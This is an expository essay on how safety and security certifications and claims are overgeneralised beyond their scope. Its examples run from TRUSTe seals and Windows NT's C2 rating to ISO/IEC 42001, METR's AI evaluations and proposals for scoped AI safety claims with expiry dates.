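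IBM's description of Granite 4.0 appears to do what these rules forbid. It would have been accurate, and not much longer, to say that IBM developed Granite 4.0 under a certified management system. IBM could argue that its description was shorthand for this.

The certifier has to enforce the rules, for example by asking for a correction or, in serious cases, withdrawing the certificate. This creates a conflict of interest, because the company making the misleading claim pays the certifier, and the claim also advertises the certifier's service. The FDA and the FTC don't have this conflict, but they can pursue only a small share of misleading advertisements.

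Some companies explain the limit themselves. Anaplan, which sells business planning software, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with a security standard that certifies a management system "rather than a single piece of software". But it soon adds that early certification draws "a clear line between empty claims and true compliance", which is far more than a certificate for a management system can do.

### When sites with a trust seal were less trustworthy

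A buyer who understands that a certificate may not cover the product might still prefer a certified company. Disorganised companies find it hard to pass audits, so the certificate could be a sign of general quality.

Benjamin Edelman tested a similar idea on websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009). The company TRUSTe sold seals to sites that met its privacy rules, and the Better Business Bureau ran a competing scheme called BBBOnLine. Edelman compared their membership lists with SiteAdvisor's ratings of about half a million popular sites. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up at websites with a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs the sites offered to check for spyware.

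| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman used Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should make a customer more confident. The condition is

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites (50 of 13,198, or 0.38%) than on trustworthy ones (874 of 516,183, or about 0.17%). A customer who saw the seal should therefore have slightly lowered their confidence that the site was trustworthy, from 97.5% to 94.6%. This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example of a voluntary test, where a pass counted against a developer.

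Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, where the sites most eager for a seal were disproportionately the bad ones. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-reports and earned fees from the sites it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because TRUSTe may have improved every site it certified and those sites may still have been worse, as a group, than the sites that never applied.

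A more serious weakness of the study is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor judged different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking those rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that its ratings came closer to what users care about, and that users treated the seals as signs of good business practice in general. If he is right about users, the mismatch strengthens his point, because people were taking a certificate for one property as evidence of another, when the study's data suggested that certified sites were less likely to have it.

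Complex sites might also be more likely both to want a seal and to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the association between TRUSTe's seal and untrustworthiness weakened but remained statistically significant.

BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and Edelman concluded that its seal had some positive value. The evidence for this is thin. Only three of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 3%, which includes the 2.5% for sites without a seal. Among the more complex sites, the estimate was unfavorable to BBBOnLine, by more than twice as much as to TRUSTe, but it was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The scheme was also slow, and it later closed to new applicants.

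### Why the result may not apply to AI certificates

TRUSTe let applicants largely assess themselves, while ISO/IEC 42001 certification requires an audit by an outside body and is closer to BBBOnLine's seal in that respect. Its payment arrangement is closer to TRUSTe's, although certifiers have some reason to be strict because they could lose their accreditation.

AI developers also have different reasons from websites for wanting a certificate. An unknown website could use a seal to reassure shoppers who would never check it. Many AI developers sell to large companies, which may demand the certificate from every supplier and have staff who can read a scope statement. If both careful and careless developers get certified because customers insist on it, a buyer will learn little from the certificate about whether a developer is careful, but it won't be a sign of carelessness either.

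Nobody can yet repeat Edelman's test on AI developers. He had an independent rating for half a million websites, 924 of which had a TRUSTe seal. Far fewer AI developers hold the certificate, and there is no comparable rating of how trustworthy their products are. His study is a good reason not to assume a seal indicates general quality, but it isn't evidence that certified AI developers are worse than others.

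Edelman's figures also suggest that a certificate can lose value over time. Of the sites with TRUSTe certificates in January 2000, SiteAdvisor later rated 1.8% untrustworthy. For January 2006, the figure was 3.4%. The comparison assumes that sites did not change their behaviour in between. Anaplan describes the list of companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates as still short, and it includes Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Anthropic. A good record among these early holders would be weak evidence about companies that get certified once every customer asks for a certificate.

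## How to write and check the scope of a claim

In 1995, the US National Security Agency gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a security rating called C2. To earn it, an operating system had to control which users could open which files and record attempts to get in. The agency had evaluated computers with no network connection, but many companies bought Windows NT to run networks. Even when an assessor defines the scope of a claim exactly, customers can believe it covers much more.

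### How the C2 rating lost a condition

Microsoft's technical documentation was accurate. Its *C2 Security* page explains that the rating covers "the base operating system" and that the networking component was still under evaluation. Microsoft's shorter sales message, *Availability of C2 Security Compliant Windows NT* (1996), told customers that they could order "C2 secure versions" by telephone.

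Those words applied the rating to the boxed product. Microsoft's rival Novell pointed out that a customer who installed the product and added a network card no longer had the configuration the agency had evaluated. Novell had a motive for saying this, because it wanted a rating for its own network software, but Microsoft's documentation supports the point.

Microsoft also left some other components out of the evaluation. Its *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says this was "not because they would not pass the evaluation, but to save time". That may well be true, but a buyer has no more evidence about these components than if they had been left out because they would fail.

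Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) describes how a security consultant at a conference in Washington read, copied and deleted protected files on a Windows NT computer without leaving a trace. He exploited a weakness of ordinary PCs by starting the machine from a floppy disk, so Windows NT's protections were not running. This shows that the C2 rating was little help to an office where strangers could reach the computers, but not that the evaluators made a mistake.

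Windows NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 but had no C2 rating until December 1999. The 1999 evaluation included networked computers, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). Until then, anyone who relied on the old rating for a network running NT 4.0 was relying on an evaluation of a different version that did not cover networked computers.

The new rating led to another exaggeration. Webster (1999), in *NT scales C2 security heights*, quotes Microsoft as saying that customers now had "formal, third-party verification of the security" of several operating systems, including Windows 95 and 98. Outsiders had validated only the cryptographic services in those two. In a later checklist, Microsoft (2000) was careful again, and warned that following every step would reproduce the software configuration but would not make a customer's own installation C2-compliant.

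A rating can properly extend to new parts, as with Novell's network software. Its evaluation rested on a document describing a whole network's security design. Novell could then add or replace a component without another evaluation of the whole, as long as evaluators had separately found that the component met the document's requirements. This arrangement is a bridging argument that everyone agreed on in advance.

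Governments have since replaced these ratings with the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The developer writes a "security target", which states the exact product and version (the "target of evaluation"), its configuration, and the developer's assumptions about its surroundings. For example, Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate in 2002 by meeting requirements intended for well-managed organisations whose users are not hostile. A bank worried about criminals would have to read the documents to learn this, because the label "Common Criteria certified" doesn't include the assumptions.

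### Suppliers and seals

Most software also depends on other companies' services. For a SOC 2 report, accountants examine how a service company protects data. The standard options are to examine a supplier's controls too or to "carve out" the supplier. In a carve-out, the report identifies the services the accountants did not examine and the controls the company expects the supplier to have.

Companies that run on Amazon's cloud routinely carve Amazon out of their audit reports. An AI company might carve out both Amazon and the developer of the model it uses. A clean report would then be no evidence about how either handles data, but a customer who reads the carve-out knows to ask both for their own reports.

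Many SOC 2 reports cover a fixed period, often six or twelve months. For the time after that period, the company can send customers a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed. The letter is a bridging argument from one period to the next, but the company signs it itself, so customers have only the company's own statement for those months.

Few shoppers will read a security target or a SOC 2 report. The FTC's Green Guides, its advice on environmental advertising, cover seals on packaging. According to the Guides, a seal that doesn't show why it was awarded probably implies that the product is good for the environment in general. A marketer who can't support that claim should state prominently which benefits the seal covers.

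One example in the Guides is a window cleaner with a seal reading "Environment Approved", from a certifier that examined 35 attributes. That is too many to list on a bottle, so the FTC would accept a notice that virtually all products affect the environment, with the address of a web page that lists the attributes.

The Guides are not law, but the FTC can take action against a seal that deceives people. In 2017, it accused the paint maker Benjamin Moore of using a "Green Promise" seal without making clear that the company had awarded the seal to itself. By the same reasoning, a "Safety Tested" seal on a chatbot should name who ran the tests and which harms the tests covered.

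### What outside evaluators of AI disclose

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, publishes the terms of its evaluations. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided, including the final version of the model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Even if they changed nothing, a reader has reason to wonder whether they would have approved a damning result.

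According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's later investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response. METR worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, and took no payment. The investigation was substantial, but it covered one attack, so citing it as a verdict on OpenAI's safety record goes beyond its scope.

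Government testers also qualify their findings. In 2024, UK AISI and the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas, including biology and hacking. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

A newer arrangement gives METR far more access to one company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether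 it considers a redaction justified.

Three weeks later, METR published two documents about Anthropic. The first was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it. That right is broader than the categories announced in October, so readers can't assume that the announced terms applied. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so outsiders know that they can't check the conclusion themselves, and roughly why.

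The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from what it calls "July 15th models" were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The headline "METR agrees that Anthropic's risk is low" would omit the date, the kind of risk and the disagreement. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 that November, four months after the date in METR's conclusion.

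METR had been more critical of the same section in an earlier report. It concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, so the risk may still have been very low.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

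None of this makes METR's findings wrong, and critics can make the argument in such detail because of METR's disclosures. But "METR has employee-like access" is a claim about what METR can see, not evidence that it could stop an unsafe release.

### What a safety claim should come with

An evaluator can only check a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that people are talking about auditing and verifying before companies have made such claims.

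A proposal from Oxford would require such claims at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want authors to list every claim that an advanced model is safe enough, along with the evidence a reviewer would need:

| Type of claim | Example | What a reviewer needs |
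|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, judging procedure, scoring rules, model version |
| Effect of alignment training | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, reward model, test procedure, the model before training |
| Red-teaming | Testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Protocol, the threshold and the reason for it, range of the tests |
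| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | The jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring rules, model version |
| Overall risk | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring criteria, qualifications of the raters |

Some of this material would help attackers, so the proposal has three levels of disclosure and requires weaker claims when outsiders can examine less of the evidence. Authors publish the evidence if they safely can, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel. If they can do neither, they may still mention the result, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

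Each claim also needs a scope statement covering the version tested, the test environment, the components that were running, and the uncertainties. The statement has no expiry date, which is a gap because people may cite a paper for years after the developer has replaced the model.

The invented submission in the proposal shows, perhaps by accident, why scope statements matter. Its title claims that training a model to refuse brings the help it gives with weapons below a critical threshold. But according to the scope statement, that result comes from a "refusal-relaxed" version of the model with all its safeguards off. A result below the threshold under those conditions would suggest that the model can't give much help, but it could hardly show that refusal training was the reason, because the testers had relaxed the refusals. The submission also reports that refusals rose from 71% to 94%,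 but on a different set of prompts, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how much help the remaining answers give.

The proposal would cover only conference papers. A company would not have to answer the proposal's questions in a system card or an advertisement, though it could choose to.

### Rewriting "the model passed our safety evaluations"

The company with the invented chatbot and the 980 refusals could replace its sentence with this:

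> From 2 to 13 March 2026, our staff tested version 2.1 of the model without filters, tools or memory. They sent it 1,000 separate requests in English for instructions on making chemical or biological weapons. It refused 980. The failure rate of 2% (95% interval 1.2% to 3.1%) was below the 5% limit we had set before the test. We did not test jailbreaks, other languages, long conversations, other kinds of harm or use by children. This result applies only to version 2.1 and expires on 30 September 2026, or earlier if we change the model or its standing instructions.

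The subject and version are now specific enough for a customer to check whether they have the same thing. The company has replaced "safety" with a behaviour that staff observed. It writes that the model "refused" rather than that it "cannot help", because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge.

The revised sentence replaces "passed" with a result and a limit. The company needs to state that it set the limit before the test, since otherwise it could have picked one just above the model's score. Some readers will think that answering 20 requests for weapons instructions is a bad result whatever the limit was, but they couldn't have judged that from the original sentence because it left out the number.

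A company can't list everything it didn't test, so the useful exclusions are the ones readers would otherwise assume it had covered. For a consumer chatbot, children are one of the main examples. The expiry has two triggers because the claim can go out of date when the company changes the model or, even if the model stays the same, when people find new ways around its refusals.

A developer can also state in advance which later versions a claim will cover. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic extended its 2025 assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models to future models within a specified scope. This is better than leaving readers to guess, provided the developer gives a reason why the later models should behave like the ones it tested.

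### Checking a second claim against the first

Suppose another company builds a homework tutor on version 2.1 and tells schools, "Our tutor won't give pupils dangerous information, because its model passed safety evaluations." A head teacher who reads this in November 2026 can compare the two claims, mark every difference, and ask for a bridging argument for each.

| Part | What the developer tested | What the tutor company claims | What to ask for |
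|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and version | Version 2.1 on its own | Version 2.1, fine-tuned on lessons, with web search and a filter | Results for the same 1,000 requests sent to the finished tutor |
| Property | Refuses requests for weapons instructions | Gives no dangerous information | Tests on drugs, self-harm and other subjects the school cares about |
| Conditions | Separate requests from staff | Pupils who can talk for hours and keep trying | Tests with long conversations, repeated attempts and jailbreaks |
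| Result | 2% failures | "Won't" | Evidence of a much lower failure rate, or a weaker word |
| Expiry | 30 September 2026 | The current school year | A new test, or evidence that nothing relevant has changed |

Both claims concern conversations in English (the school doesn't teach in any other language), so that part needs no argument.

Some bridging arguments are easy to supply. If the filter can only block answers, adding it can't make the tutor answer a request that the model alone would have refused. The head teacher can accept this without new data. Adding web search requires a new test, because it may bring in dangerous information that the model didn't have. Fine-tuning also requires one, because even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals.

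The difference in conditions is larger than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A persistent pupil would therefore probably get an answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure could be higher or lower, but a test with one attempt per request can't rule out that repeated attempts would succeed.

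If the tutor company has no answers, the head teacher can narrow the company's claim to what the evidence supports, which is that in March the model underneath the tutor refused 98% of simple requests for weapons instructions. This is true but of little use to a school. The tutor company would have known which tests it had to run itself if the model's developer had given it a component safety case.

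### Whether disclosures change what people believe

A scope statement limits spillover only if people read it and change their minds. The best evidence comes from food advertising. Andrews, Netemeyer and Burton (1998), in *Consumer Generalization of Nutrient Content Claims in Advertising*, showed 365 shoppers in Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles advertisements for a margarine. Each headline was about taste, promised "No Cholesterol" or called the margarine healthy. Some of the advertisements with a cholesterol or health claim also had a footnote giving the fat content as 14 grams per serving, which the FDA counts as high.

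| Advertisement | Fat rating (1 = low, 7 = high) | Health rating (1 = healthy, 7 = unhealthy) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste headline | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| "No Cholesterol" or "healthy" headline, no footnote | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Same headlines, with grams of fat | 3.49 | 2.52 |
| Same headlines, with grams and share of daily limit | 3.01 | 2.49 |
| Same headlines, with the FDA's judgement that this is high and a sentence on cancer | 4.11 | 3.21 |

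Shoppers who saw "No Cholesterol" on its own gave the margarine a fat rating of 1.98, although the headline didn't mention fat. This spillover affected beliefs about closely related properties and weakened for less related ones. The cholesterol and health headlines didn't significantly change people's beliefs about the risk of cancer or heart disease.

All three footnotes helped. The two with only numbers brought ratings back to roughly the level seen with the taste headline, removing most or all of the claim's effect. Adding the share of the daily limit did no better than giving the grams alone. But people who saw the taste headline were already too optimistic about the fat. Only the footnote with the FDA's judgement seems to have corrected some of that optimism too, and the average rating with it was still barely above the middle of the scale.

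The shoppers saw the advertisement twice in an interview room and then answered questions about it. Someone turning the pages of a magazine might not notice the footnote at all, so the effect in ordinary life was probably smaller.

The shoppers' inference was also unreliable. *No fat, no sugar, no salt … no problem?* (Taillie, Ng and colleagues, 2017) found that food and drink with "low" or "no" claims did not necessarily have a better nutritional profile than products without them.

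Disclosures have worked less consistently for qualified health claims, which the FDA allows when the evidence for a health benefit is weak, as long as manufacturers disclose this on the label. For example, a claim that tomatoes may reduce the risk of prostate cancer must come with the sentence "FDA concludes that there is little scientific evidence supporting this claim." In experiments in the mid-2000s, shoppers had trouble using such wording to distinguish stronger evidence from weaker evidence. Letter grades made the order clearer, but some people thought the grades rated the food itself. The grades were meant to limit the claim but created a new misunderstanding, much as "AI Safety Level 3" can sound like a score.

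Experiments on AI labels mostly show that labels raise trust, but not whether people know what the labels cover. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label made them more willing to trust and use an AI system, especially when the stakes were high. Two of the 2025 studies described earlier, on safe_mode and on labelled AI images, come closer to testing what people think a label covers, because both found that people read too much into a label or its absence.

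None of these studies compared a vague safety claim with a scoped one. Researchers could show one group of parents "the model passed our safety evaluations" and another group the rewritten version, then ask both groups how likely the chatbot is to refuse a request for weapons instructions and how safe it is for a child. If scoping works, the second group should be less confident that the chatbot is safe for a child, but no less confident that it would refuse the weapons request. If the second group were less confident about both, the longer wording would just be making people warier in general.

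### Short labels and better names

Hardly anyone will probably read a paragraph of test conditions. People choosing an app usually want a word or a symbol, and a company that supplies only the paragraph may lose customers to one that writes "safe". But a short label can mislead even when it is accurate, as Chrome's "connection is secure" did.

But the margarine footnotes suggest that the usefulness of a short version depends on which facts it keeps. "1,000 single-turn requests in English" is precise but hard to use without expertise, like the grams of fat. "Tested for weapons misuse only. Not tested for use by children" is more like the FDA's judgement that the fat was high. It is eleven words long, and a parent can act on it. The full claim can be available separately for schools, journalists and regulators, as the list of 35 attributes is for the window cleaner.

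Some parents will read "not tested" on this kind of label as "dangerous", which the evidence doesn't support either. Admitting limits may also create its own halo effect, as with Anthropic's risk factors. Both effects seem smaller than the ones they would replace, but that is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment.

Changing the name may work better than explaining it. The plainer name weights_only had a smaller effect, which suggests this, although the settings differed in more than their names. Renaming takes little effort if the new name describes the property. For example, "weapons safeguards, level 3" would be harder to mistake for a general rating than "AI Safety Level 3". Renaming would do less to reduce the halo effect.

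Removing a label makes sense when nearly every product has earned it, as happened with the padlock. But removing a label that still separates better products from worse ones would leave careful buyers with less information. Few developers test their chatbots over months of conversation with teenagers, so a label for such testing would be useful, as long as its name included the word "teenagers" and the tests were good.
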